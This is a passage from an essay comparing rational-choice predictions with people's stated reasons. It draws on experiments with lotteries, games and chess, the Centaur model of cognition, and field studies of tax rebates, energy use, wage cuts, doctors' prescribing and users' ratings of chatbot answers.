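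The rule works badly for mistakes that people repeat, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out. Suppose the commuter hasn't heard about the new charge, pays by a monthly bill, and drives every day for a week. If b is 0.5 and each day's choice is independent, the chance of this is about one in 19 million. Setting b to zero raises it to one in 243, but then her choices are modelled as random, although she does the same thing every day. A negative b would fit better still, but would imply that she prefers to waste her money. She could explain the mistake by saying "I thought it was still £2".

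The rule also makes the counterfactual test a matter of degree. With b at 0.5, she has a 96% chance of leaving the car at home. That chance would fall to 94% without the health benefit of cycling and to 45% with the old £2 charge, so the charge affects her choice much more. Even at the old price, though, she might have left the car at home on any particular morning.

### How much there is to predict

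If a model correctly predicts 55% of someone's choices, it may be nearly perfect or very poor, depending on how predictable those choices are. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed a way to tell. They define a theory's completeness as the share of the achievable improvement over a naive forecast that the theory captures:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error).

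The lowest achievable error was estimated from problems that many people had faced. For each problem, some people's answers were used to predict other people's answers. No theory based only on the problem can predict much better than this.

They first applied the measure to risky choices. In an earlier experiment, 179 students in Zurich had considered 50 lotteries, each with two possible outcomes, and said what certain payment would be worth as much to them as each lottery. These were the results:

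| Forecast | Average squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| The lottery's average payoff (naive) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Looking up other students' answers | 65.58 | 100% |

The naive forecast is already a rational-choice model of someone who wants money and doesn't mind risk. Expected utility also allows for people who value each extra franc less than the one before, but this barely improved the forecasts. Cumulative prospect theory, developed by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, allows for people who treat gains and losses differently and overweight or underweight probabilities. In the version that fitted the students best, an even chance counted for about as much as a one-in-three chance should.

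So knowing that the students wanted money and knew the odds was not enough to predict their answers well. How they treated the odds also mattered. Prospect theory describes this very accurately on average, but it doesn't show what any student was thinking. Its completeness of 95% also doesn't mean that it predicts individuals well. Different students gave different answers about the same lottery, so even the best possible forecast from the lottery alone was often wrong. An observer who knew how much a particular student disliked risk might do better.

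A theory can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) tested for this in three models of how people play games by checking how well they fit invented data. The models' completeness on real choices ranged from 44% to 73%. All three fitted the real choices much better than the invented ones, so flexibility alone doesn't explain their success.

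### Playing for points

In experiments on games, researchers try to fix people's goals by assigning a payoff to each outcome. Fudenberg and colleagues give this example, in which two players choose at the same time. Your payoff comes first in each pair:

| | She picks A | She picks B | She picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| You pick A | 40, 40 | 10, 20 | 70, 30 |
| You pick B | 20, 10 | 80, 80 | 0, 100 |
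| You pick C | 30, 70 | 100, 0 | 60, 60 |

Suppose you want as many points as possible for yourself. If you think the other player will choose at random, your best choice is C, which earns 63 on average. But if you expect her to reason the same way and pick C, your best choice is A, which earns 70 against C. To predict your choice, we need to know both your goal and what you expect her to do.

Option B always earns you less than C, so the model can't explain why you would pick it. You might pick B hoping that you both earn 80. In that case you care about her points as well as your own, so the payoffs alone don't determine your goals.

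Equilibrium, the traditional solution in game theory, is a poor guide to what people do when they first play a game. In an equilibrium, neither player could gain by changing her choice alone, as when both players pick A in this game. The cognitive hierarchy model instead assumes that some players choose at random, some respond to random play, and others respond to a mixture of these less sophisticated players. For every game in the data, the model's best prediction was the option that does best against random play, which is C in this game.

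Fudenberg and colleagues tested the model on several groups of games with three options each, where a random guess would be right a third of the time:

| Kind of game | Model's correct predictions | Best achievable | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No option is always worse than another | 51% | 59% | 68% |
| The players could earn much more in total by choosing an option the model doesn't predict | 56% | 66% | 67% |
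| One option is much better than the rest against random play | 72% | 73% | 97% |

When one option was much better than the others, the model was about as accurate as any forecast from the payoffs could be. This is good evidence that people respond to their goals, but it doesn't show how they do it. Someone who picks C may expect the other player to choose at random, or may have added up her own points in each row without considering the other player. If she says that "C had the biggest numbers", that favours the second explanation, whereas the model's predictions fit both equally well.

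People can be hard to model even when their goal is clear. Fudenberg and colleagues also asked people to invent sequences of eight coin flips, and told them they would be paid only if a computer couldn't confidently identify the sequences as human-made. Someone who did this perfectly would be equally likely to write heads or tails each time, so the rational-choice prediction is the same as the naive one and its completeness is zero. People tend to expect tails after a run of heads, but even the best theory tested captured only 24% of what was predictable.

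### Chess

In chess, the rules define winning, and computers can find better moves than any human. An engine that looks for the best move is therefore close to a rational-choice model based on the actual circumstances. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) found that such engines were not good at predicting the moves people make on the website Lichess. They left out the openings, which players often memorise, and moves by players who were nearly out of time.

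To check whether a weaker engine would play more like a weak human, the researchers tested 15 versions of Stockfish, a leading engine, each limited to looking a certain number of moves ahead. Stronger versions predicted people's moves better than weaker ones, even when the people were fairly weak players. So human players don't seem to differ from engines merely by looking less far ahead.

The researchers then trained a model called Maia on human games to predict people's moves. It was much more accurate than Stockfish or Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. They trained nine versions on players of different skill levels, and each was most accurate for players near the level it was trained on. Players at a given level apparently make similar mistakes, which a model can learn from examples but can't deduce from the goal of winning.

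Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, report newer figures for 884,049 positions from fast games:

| Model | Human moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

A typical position offers at least 20 legal moves, so a random guess would be right at most about 5% of the time. We don't know how complete these models are, because most positions after the opening occur too rarely to look up what other people did.

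A chess player who wants only to win hardly needs to know how the current position arose, apart from a few rules about castling and repeated positions. Yet Monroe and colleagues found that their models predicted moves substantially better when they were also given the previous seven positions. *Otter* (2026) describes a model that predicted 47.6% of moves in somewhat slower games from the position alone, and 55.2% when it was also given earlier moves and the players' use of time.

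Monroe and colleagues suggest that earlier moves help predict later ones because people form plans and reveal their weaknesses. If a player moves her bishop as part of an attack she planned five moves ago, she may be able to tell us so, while an engine would evaluate the move from the current position alone. This is some reason to ask her. But earlier moves might also help a model by showing how careless she is, which she may not know.

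Even in chess, an observer may describe a player's goal too loosely. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that winning a tennis match differs from winning it within a set number of minutes, and that it is generally hard to tell which goal someone has. A chess player who wants to win before her bus arrives may make riskier moves than one who just wants to win. If we record both goals as "to win", we will mistake the difference in their moves for noise.

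### A model of any experiment

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to predict people's choices in any psychology experiment that someone can describe in words. They built a model called Centaur by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on more than ten million choices by some 60,000 people in 160 experiments.

Centaur predicted the choices of people it hadn't been trained on better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments used to compare the two. It assigned an average probability of about 64% to the responses people actually made, compared with 57% for the specialised models, using a kind of average that heavily penalises confident mistakes.

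Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain why this kind of success can mislead us. Suppose a woman chooses between two slot machines for a hundred rounds. The first pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, but after 50 rounds they swap. She starts with the first machine and changes to the second a few rounds after the swap. A model that always predicts she will repeat her last choice will be right in almost every round. But the model doesn't take into account the payouts, which are her reason for choosing each machine, so if it played the game itself, it would never switch.

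When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play this game by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur make its own choices in some experiments, and reported that it behaved much like people. In one of these experiments, people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur explored about as much as people do, but Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't respond to the number of choices left as people do.

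Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that Centaur doesn't propose any mechanism by which people think. They say Centaur could learn equally well from data in which people remembered long lists better than short ones, which no serious theory of memory would allow. *Science* (2025) reported that critics also pointed to Centaur's superhuman reaction times and digit recall. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, see its understanding of instructions as a fundamental limitation. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes the inference that a model shares people's mechanisms because it reproduces their behaviour.

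Despite these criticisms, Centaur can still help researchers find reasons. Binz and colleagues used it to study an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, liked them. The researchers first used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a possible explanation of the choices. In that explanation, people chose the product that more experts liked and followed the most reliable expert if there was a tie.

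This rule fitted the choices better than the strategies in the original study, which included weighing all the ratings by the experts' reliability. But Centaur correctly predicted some choices that the rule got wrong, where people chose the product that fewer experts liked, apparently because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the tie-break with a weighted average of the two heuristics, counting the experts and following the best one. The new model fitted the choices about as well as Centaur, and a person can read it. It also agrees with the finding that the classically rational method best described only 40% of the people choosing homes and films.

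In this case, a model that provided no reasons helped researchers find a consideration they had underrated, but they couldn't tell from the average which consideration decided a particular person's choice. To find out, they could have removed the best expert's approval and seen whether that person chose differently, or they could have asked that person.

### Who is easier to model

In chess, practice seems to make people easier to predict. *Matilda* (2026) reports that Maia-3 predicted 52% of the moves of players rated 900 to 1200 and 61% for those rated 2500 to 2800, but only 58% for players above 2800. Maia-3 learned from human games, so these figures don't directly test a rational-choice model. But McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Stockfish, which only looks for good moves, also predicted stronger players better than weaker ones. We'd expect this if experience brings people's choices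 closer to the ones that serve their goals.

People with no practice can also be easy to predict if one option is clearly better, as it was in the games where the cognitive hierarchy model was 97% complete. The noisy-choice rule implies this too, because a larger difference in value makes people more likely to choose the best option. Even a taxi driver who knows every route should be hard to predict when two routes take about the same time.

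More data about a person may not improve predictions much. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) adjusted Maia-2 to fit the games of particular strong players, but this improved its average accuracy by only 0.5%. Detailed knowledge of how strong players generally move apparently provides most of what such a model can learn about any one of them. However, the paper treats accuracy as a poor measure of a player's style, and her personal reasons may show in her style.

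A model will also do worse if the observer misunderstands how the agent experiences her situation. Suppose an autistic woman leaves a party early. Her friend, who isn't autistic, knows that she enjoys company and hates being bored, so he concludes that she was bored. She says that the flashing lights were hurting her eyes. Even if he knew that she dislikes pain, his model lacked the fact that the lights hurt her, which her answer supplies. An observer should be less confident in his own explanation when the agent experiences the world very differently from him, though an imaginary case can't show how accurate autistic people's stated reasons are.

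## Field studies that checked stated reasons and incentives against behaviour

Imaginary cases can't show how often people explain themselves correctly. In the five real cases below, researchers asked people about their behaviour, and they or others measured that behaviour separately. The cases were chosen because their results differ, so the number that support each explanation doesn't give a general rate. These people's goals are also known less exactly than the commuter's, so we have to assume ordinary ones, such as profit for a firm or a steady standard of living for a household.

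### Tax rebates

In the spring and summer of 2008, the American government sent money to about 130 million taxpayers to stimulate the economy. A single person typically got $600 and a couple $1,200, plus $300 for each child.

Suppose a household wants to keep its standard of living steady from year to year. If it has savings, it can spread a $900 payment over 30 years, at $30 a year, so it should hardly change what it buys when the money arrives. A household with no savings and no way to borrow may have been putting off purchases, and should spend much more of the payment straight away.

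Parker and Souleles (2019), in *Reported Effects versus Revealed-Preference Estimates*, compared how households said they used the rebate with how they actually used it. One group of households came from the government's Consumer Expenditure Survey, and the other from a panel run by the market research company Nielsen, whose members scan the barcodes on their shopping. Both groups said whether the rebate had led them mostly to spend more, save more or pay off debt. In the government survey, 32% said they had mostly spent it, 17% saved it and 51% paid off debt. The Nielsen households also estimated how many extra dollars they were spending because of the rebate.

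The date of each payment depended partly on the last two digits of the recipient's Social Security number, which are effectively random. Parker and Souleles could therefore compare households that had just received the money with similar ones still waiting for it, and estimate how much spending the payments caused. Economists call this a revealed-preference estimate. It measures how people reacted, whether or not their reaction served their goals, so it isn't the prediction of a rational-choice model.

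| Average share of the payment spent | Government survey | Nielsen panel |
|---|---|---|
| According to households' reports | 40–58% | 27–50% |
| Estimated from payment dates | 57–67% | 33–48% |

The reported figures are ranges because they depend on how one converts an answer such as "mostly spend" into a percentage. The estimates from payment dates also involve some guesswork. For example, Nielsen records only household goods, so the researchers had to scale up its figures to cover other spending. Still, the two methods agree fairly well.

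Households' answers also matched differences in their spending. In the government survey, those who said they had mostly spent the rebate increased their total spending by 122% of its value, compared with 53% for the rest. The first figure can exceed 100% because the survey counts the full price of a car even if the buyer used the rebate only as a deposit.

Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis wrote in 1942 that answers to hypothetical questions were "valueless because the subject cannot know how he would react". The rebate question was easier than the ones they had in mind, because the households knew both situations well, having recently received the money and lived most of their lives without such a payment. The households also had little reason to lie. Parker and Souleles contrast this with a study of small loans by Dean Karlan, Adam Osman and Jonathan Zinman, which found that borrowers'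 reports of their spending were biased and attributed the bias to strategic answers. A borrower might well tell a lender that she had spent the loan on her shop when she had spent it on groceries.

Households' reports and estimates based on payment dates gave different results for households with little cash. In the Nielsen panel, households without two months' income in reserve reported spending 48% of the payment, and those with such a reserve reported 51%. The estimates based on payment dates showed the first group spending 7.5% of the payment on household goods within a month and the second only 2.1%. Only these estimates matched the rational-choice model's prediction that households with less in reserve would spend more.

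The reports may not have been wrong. In the government survey, estimated total spending was 45% for households with little cash and 48% for the others, but these estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large difference in either direction. Households with savings may have spent more on things that Nielsen doesn't record, such as cars and services, or they may have counted purchases they would have made anyway. Parker and Souleles also suggest that people may judge their spending against their own habits. A man who normally spends every cheque in a week may say he mostly saved the rebate if it lasted him a month.

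Households' reports matched the average effect of the rebate well, and much better than a guess based on the assumption that most of them were smoothing their spending over a lifetime. The model was better at predicting who would spend more on groceries and other household goods.

An effect is not quite the same as a reason, though. Someone may know that the rebate led her to spend an extra $400 without knowing why she bought a television instead of saving the money. To report that effect, she has to apply the counterfactual test to herself by asking what she would have bought without the rebate. The study is therefore good evidence that people can sometimes answer counterfactual questions about themselves. But it compared groups, and one household's overestimate can cancel out another's underestimate, so individual reports may have been much less accurate than the averages.

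### Home energy use

In *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected* (2008), Nolan, Schultz and colleagues surveyed 810 Californians by telephone, asking how important various reasons were in their decisions to save energy. On a scale from 1 to 4, protecting the environment averaged 3.41, benefiting society 3.17 and saving money 3.07. The fact that many other people were trying to save energy came last, at 2.93.

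Yet people's beliefs about how often their neighbours tried to save energy best predicted how often they said they tried themselves. The correlation was 0.45, compared with 0.06 for the belief that saving energy protects the environment and 0.03 for the belief that it saves money. These correlations don't show what caused what, because people who save energy may assume that their neighbours do too. People who gave more importance to money or the environment as reasons also reported trying harder, even after the researchers took account of their beliefs about other people.

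The researchers then ran an experiment in San Marcos, California, where they hung messages on people's front doors in summer. Every household received four messages, each about a different way of saving energy. One message suggested using fans instead of air conditioning. Some households read that this could save them up to $54 a month, others that it would prevent up to 262 pounds of greenhouse gases a month, and others that it would help future generations. A fourth group read that 77% of San Marcos residents often used fans already, and a control group got the suggestion without a reason. Interviewers later asked people how much the messages had motivated them, and the researchers read their electricity meters.

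If the residents wanted lower bills and a comfortable house, a simple rational-choice model implies that the message about money should have worked at least as well as the others. News about the neighbours changes neither the price of electricity nor how hot the house gets, so it should have had no effect. These were the results, adjusted for how much electricity each group had used before:

| Message | How motivating residents found it (1–4) | Electricity used per day |
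|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 1.76 | 16.10 kWh |
| Money | 1.86 | 17.45 kWh |
| No reason given | 1.94 | 17.36 kWh |
| Future generations | 1.99 | 17.52 kWh |
| Environment | 2.07 | 16.89 kWh |

Households that read about their neighbours found the messages least motivating but used about 1.2 kWh a day less than the other groups combined. (The paper gives lower averages elsewhere, but the same gap.) But only 46 of these households had usable meter readings, and a month later the difference was no longer statistically significant. The environmental message may have worked nearly as well, since the published standard errors suggest that the 0.79 kWh gap between that group and the neighbours group could easily be due to chance.

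The experiment doesn't establish that either explanation failed, even though residents ranked the most effective message last and the message about money did no better than no reason at all. It tested which messages would change people's behaviour, and people can already be acting on a reason that a new message fails to strengthen. Someone who uses a fan to save money learns little from a leaflet that tells her fans are cheap. Nolan and colleagues similarly suggest that the environmental message may have reached people who were already convinced. A direct test of the rational-choice model would have to change the price of electricity, which this experiment did not do.

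Hearing about their neighbours might have given people a good reason to switch to fans. A resident who had assumed that fans were useless in a San Marcos summer could infer from the 77% figure that they work well enough. She might then correctly say that she uses a fan because it keeps her cool and costs less, although she wouldn't have tried it without the message.

A related experiment makes this less plausible as a full explanation. In *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (Schultz, Nolan and colleagues, 2007), households learned how much energy the average home in their neighbourhood used. Those that had been using more than average cut back, but those that had been using less increased their use. Someone who saves energy to lower her bills or protect the climate gains nothing from using more because her neighbours do. It seems simpler to suppose that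 she drifted towards what was normal, though perhaps she decided that she had been more frugal than she needed to be.

The San Marcos study also doesn't show whether the residents who denied being influenced were the ones who changed their electricity use, because it compared each group's average rating with its average use, much as Nisbett and Wilson compared groups of students. A woman who said that the message about her neighbours hadn't motivated her may have been right, even if it had motivated the family next door.

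### Pay cuts in recessions

In a recession, most firms neither cut pay nor replace their workers with cheaper ones. A firm that wants to maximise profit should apparently do one or the other, because there are more workers than jobs and some would work for less than those who are still employed. Pay would then fall, as the price of lettuce does when there is too much of it.

The Yale economist Truman Bewley asked them why. During the recession of the early 1990s, he carried out 336 interviews in the north-eastern United States with managers, union leaders, recruiters and people who advised the unemployed. Bewley (2007), in *Insights Gained from Conversations with Labor Market Decision Makers*, says he let people talk without a fixed list of questions. He chose interviewees who were interesting or well informed rather than a random sample, so he couldn't estimate how common any practice was.

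Managers said that cutting pay would damage morale. They expected workers to take a cut as an insult, because they were used to getting raises for good work, and then to resent the drop in their standard of living. The managers feared that workers would stop helping each other, making suggestions and working well without supervision, and that the best would leave first. They worried less that people would do routine tasks more slowly.

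Managers said they avoided pay cuts because cuts would cost the firm more than they saved. This is consistent with the profit motive, and it is a rational-choice explanation that takes account of how workers react. The simple model failed because it ignored those reactions. As in the dispute between Lester and Machlup over what determines how many workers a firm employs, the conclusion depends largely on which model we compare with the managers' answers.

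The managers' reasoning makes sense given their costs. According to Bewley, wages in many firms are only 5% to 10% of revenue, because most of their costs are for things they buy from other firms. Suppose a firm has sales of $10 million a year and pays $1 million in wages. A 10% pay cut saves it $100,000. If lower morale reduces sales by 2%, the firm loses $200,000 in revenue. The pay cut then loses money unless the firm also saves at least $100,000 on materials and other costs.

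The interviews also counted against John Maynard Keynes's theory that workers resist pay cuts because they would fall behind workers at other firms. Econlib (2013) recounts that Bewley was at first sympathetic to this theory but abandoned it because his interviews showed that most workers had little idea what other firms paid and cared much more about how their pay compared with their colleagues'.

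The managers probably did not cite morale mainly to sound considerate, because they readily gave Bewley less flattering explanations too. They preferred layoffs to pay cuts partly because layoffs "get the misery out the door", whereas workers whose pay had fallen would still be there, complaining to each other.

Later experiments tested whether the managers were right about workers. For *Do Wage Cuts Damage Work Morale?* (2010), Kube, Maréchal and Puppe hired people to catalogue library books. The workers expected €15 an hour, but some learned on arrival that they would get only €10, and others €20. Those whose pay was cut produced over 20% less than those who got what they expected, and the effect persisted. Raising pay did not increase output. In another experiment, reported by Slate, people sold cards in pairs, and when a manager cut the pay of only one of them, that person sold 30% fewer.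 This fits what Bewley heard about workers comparing their pay with their colleagues'.

These results suggest the managers' belief was true, but the managers may still have acted for another reason. The library workers also had a temporary job and took a larger cut than any manager would normally consider. Bewley's informants thought a cut of more than 15% or 20% would be devastating.

Better evidence about the managers' own reasons comes from situations in which morale mattered less. Bewley found that firms sometimes cut pay when they could convince workers that it would save many jobs, and that these cuts did little harm to morale. Employers also cut the pay of new recruits in jobs with high turnover, where new workers rarely compared their pay with that of people hired long before. Within a year, fast-food restaurants in his neighbourhood cut pay for new staff from about $6.50 an hour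 to the minimum wage of $4.27. So employers did take advantage of the recession when they thought it would not upset their existing workers.

This is close to a counterfactual test, but it has two weaknesses. A pay cut that saves a firm from closing is both worth more to the firm and easier for workers to accept, so we can't tell which made the difference. Accounts of when firms cut pay also aren't entirely consistent. The St. Louis Fed's *Cutting Workers' Pay Isn't Worth the Savings, Says Economist* (1999) summarises Bewley as saying managers resist pay cuts even when the company is in danger of closing.

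Managers interviewed for *A Shred of Evidence on Theories of Wage Stickiness* (1989) gave a similar explanation, saying that workers' sense of fairness strongly affected how hard they worked. But wage cuts were surprisingly common, even in a booming economy, so there may be less wage stickiness to explain than economists had assumed. In *Fairness, Reciprocity, and Wage Rigidity*, Bewley reviewed field studies, surveys and experiments on the subject and found remarkable agreement among them.

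Here the stated reason explained the behaviour better than the simple model did, and also showed how to improve the model. An economist who knew only that firms want profit would not have known to include workers' resentment before asking.

### Doctors and payments

Drug companies buy doctors lunch while their representatives talk about a new drug. Most doctors say this doesn't affect them. Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee (2001), in *Of Principles and Pens*, asked junior doctors at an American teaching hospital about drug companies' promotions. Of the doctors, 61% said promotions didn't influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought other doctors were equally unaffected.

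Suppose doctors want their patients to get well and also want money. A rational-choice model doesn't obviously predict that a free lunch from a drug representative will affect what they prescribe. A doctor who has already eaten gains nothing by prescribing the drug, unless he thinks it will get him invited again, and a meal is worth little to someone with a doctor's income. A model in which he learns something useful from the representative does predict an effect, but then he prescribes the drug because he thinks it will help.

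DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues (2016) studied four heavily promoted drugs in *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries*. Doctors who had accepted even one meal promoting a drug were more likely to prescribe it over its rivals. Their odds of doing so were 18% higher for a cholesterol drug and 70% higher for a blood-pressure drug, although the average meal cost less than $20.

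This doesn't show that the meals caused the prescriptions. Companies may invite doctors who already prescribe a drug, and doctors who like it may be keener to hear about it. To address this, Carey, Lieber and Miller (2021), in *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D*, followed doctors over time. They found that doctors prescribed more of a company's drug in the months just after it paid them, and that their prescribing hadn't been diverging from that of unpaid doctors before the payment. This is much better evidence of a causal effect, though it can't separate the effect of the food from that of the sales talk. Doctors also switched to slightly less effective drugs after being paid, which counts a little against the idea that they were just learning which drug was best.

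Many of the doctors who denied any influence were therefore probably wrong, but they may still have been right about their reasons. Professor Moody marked essays down because they struck him as pedestrian, and they struck him that way because he was in a bad mood. Similarly, a doctor may prescribe a drug because he thinks it works best, and think so partly because of a pleasant lunch. We could test this by showing him a good trial in which a rival drug did better. If he switches, his patients' health was probably his reason for prescribing the first drug.

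Incentives explain doctors' behaviour better when a payment depends on what they do. Medicare pays American doctors a fee for each service, and in 1997 it redrew the regions it uses to set those fees. This raised fees in some areas and lowered them in others, for reasons that had little to do with how local doctors treated their patients. Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, found that when fees rose by 2%, doctors provided about 3% more care. The response was strongest for elective procedures such as cataract surgery, where doctors have more discretion.

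In *Overtreatment in the United States*, Lyu and colleagues (2017) surveyed about 2,100 American doctors about unnecessary treatment, which 85% blamed on fear of being sued and 59% on pressure from patients. But 71% also shared the economists' view that doctors are more likely to perform unnecessary procedures when they profit from them.

The fee study supports the rational-choice model's prediction, but it doesn't show that any particular surgeon operated for the money. Higher fees might let a clinic hire another nurse and stay open on Saturdays, so that it can operate on more people who need it. In that case the fee would explain why the clinic did more operations, and each surgeon could still truthfully say that he operated because the patient couldn't see. To compare the two explanations directly, a study would need to ask doctors for their reasons and then change the same doctors' fees,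 and none of these studies did that.

### Ratings of AI responses

Chatbot users often tell companies what they want, and companies also learn from how users rate answers. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) checked whether users' stated preferences match their ratings. They used a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people first rated how important it was to them that an AI system's answers had qualities such as being factual, safe or creative. Each person then held several conversations. At the start of each, up to four AI models answered the same question, and the person scored every answer from 1 to 100.

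Here people's stated goals can serve as the starting point for a rational-choice model. If a woman says she cares more about facts than creativity, the model implies that she will score factual answers higher than someone with the opposite priorities would. People had no other incentive, since they gained nothing by preferring one answer to another.

The researchers used features of each answer's text to stand in for the qualities people had named. For example, they counted numbers and names as a sign that an answer was informative, and cautious phrases as a sign that it was safe. How strongly people said they prioritised a quality made almost no difference to how much they rewarded the matching feature. They rewarded length most, which the survey had never asked about. Among answers to the same question, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. Lists and headings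 raised the score by 1.9 points and refusals lowered it by 2.1, on the same kind of scale.

The weak link between stated priorities and text features doesn't show that people don't know what they want, because most of the features turned out to be poor measures of what people had in mind. For instance, people didn't find answers with more cautious phrases any safer. The researchers then used other participants' ratings of each AI model for safety, factuality and so on. With this measure, people who said they cared more about a quality did give higher scores to models that others thought were strong on it. The average effect was 0.93 points, compared with 0.08 for the text features, and it disappeared when the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality.

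Part of the gap may therefore come from asking people abstract questions and checking their answers against concrete details. Participants' more specific requests support this. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later rewarded length less, and those who had asked for longer ones rewarded it more. Their relative priorities among the abstract qualities didn't predict how they felt about length.

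But the study can't show that abstractness is the explanation. The survey questions were about facts and safety, while the requests were about length, so the two differed in subject as well as in how concrete they were. The measure based on other people's ratings also averages many opinions, which makes it more reliable than a count of cautious phrases. Chen and colleagues suggest asking people both abstract and concrete questions about the same qualities before they rate anything.

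After the conversation, people also gave reasons for each choice by rating how much each quality had mattered in choosing their favourite answer. These ratings matched how good they thought the answer was on that quality much more closely than any feature of the text. If someone chose a long answer and said it was informative, she may well have been right about her reason, since people did tend to find longer answers more informative. Or she may have liked the answer first and then credited it with every good quality on the list. We can't tell which, because she rated the answer's qualities and how much they mattered at the same time.

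The priorities people stated in the survey were of little use for predicting which answers they would prefer. A model that ignored differences between people ranked 65.8% of pairs of answers correctly. Adding a person's stated priorities brought no detectable improvement, and adding their specific requests from other conversations raised the figure by only 0.13 percentage points.

This is a problem for anyone who starts from known goals. We assumed that the commuter values her health at £2 a day, but in practice we would have to ask her, and her answer might depend on whether we asked about "health" or about half an hour on a bicycle in the rain.

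### The five cases compared

| Case | What people said | What incentives implied | What the check found | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rebates | They spent roughly half, with or without savings | Little spending, except by households short of cash | Roughly half spent; on household goods, more by those short of cash | Reports on the average, the model on who spent more |
| Home energy | The environment matters most, neighbours least | Messages about money should work, and news about neighbours shouldn't | News about neighbours cut use most, at least for a month | Neither, though the test was of messages, not of existing reasons |
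| Pay cuts | Cutting pay would hurt morale | Cut pay when workers are plentiful | Pay cuts reduced output in experiments | Reports, which also improved the model |
| Doctors | Promotions don't influence me; lawsuits and patients cause overtreatment | Higher fees bring more care; the effect of a meal is unclear | Prescribing rose after payments, and care rose with fees | The model on fees; unclear on meals |
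| AI responses | Facts, safety and other broad qualities matter | People should reward the qualities they value | They rewarded length, but also models that others thought strong on those qualities | Depends on how one measures the qualities |
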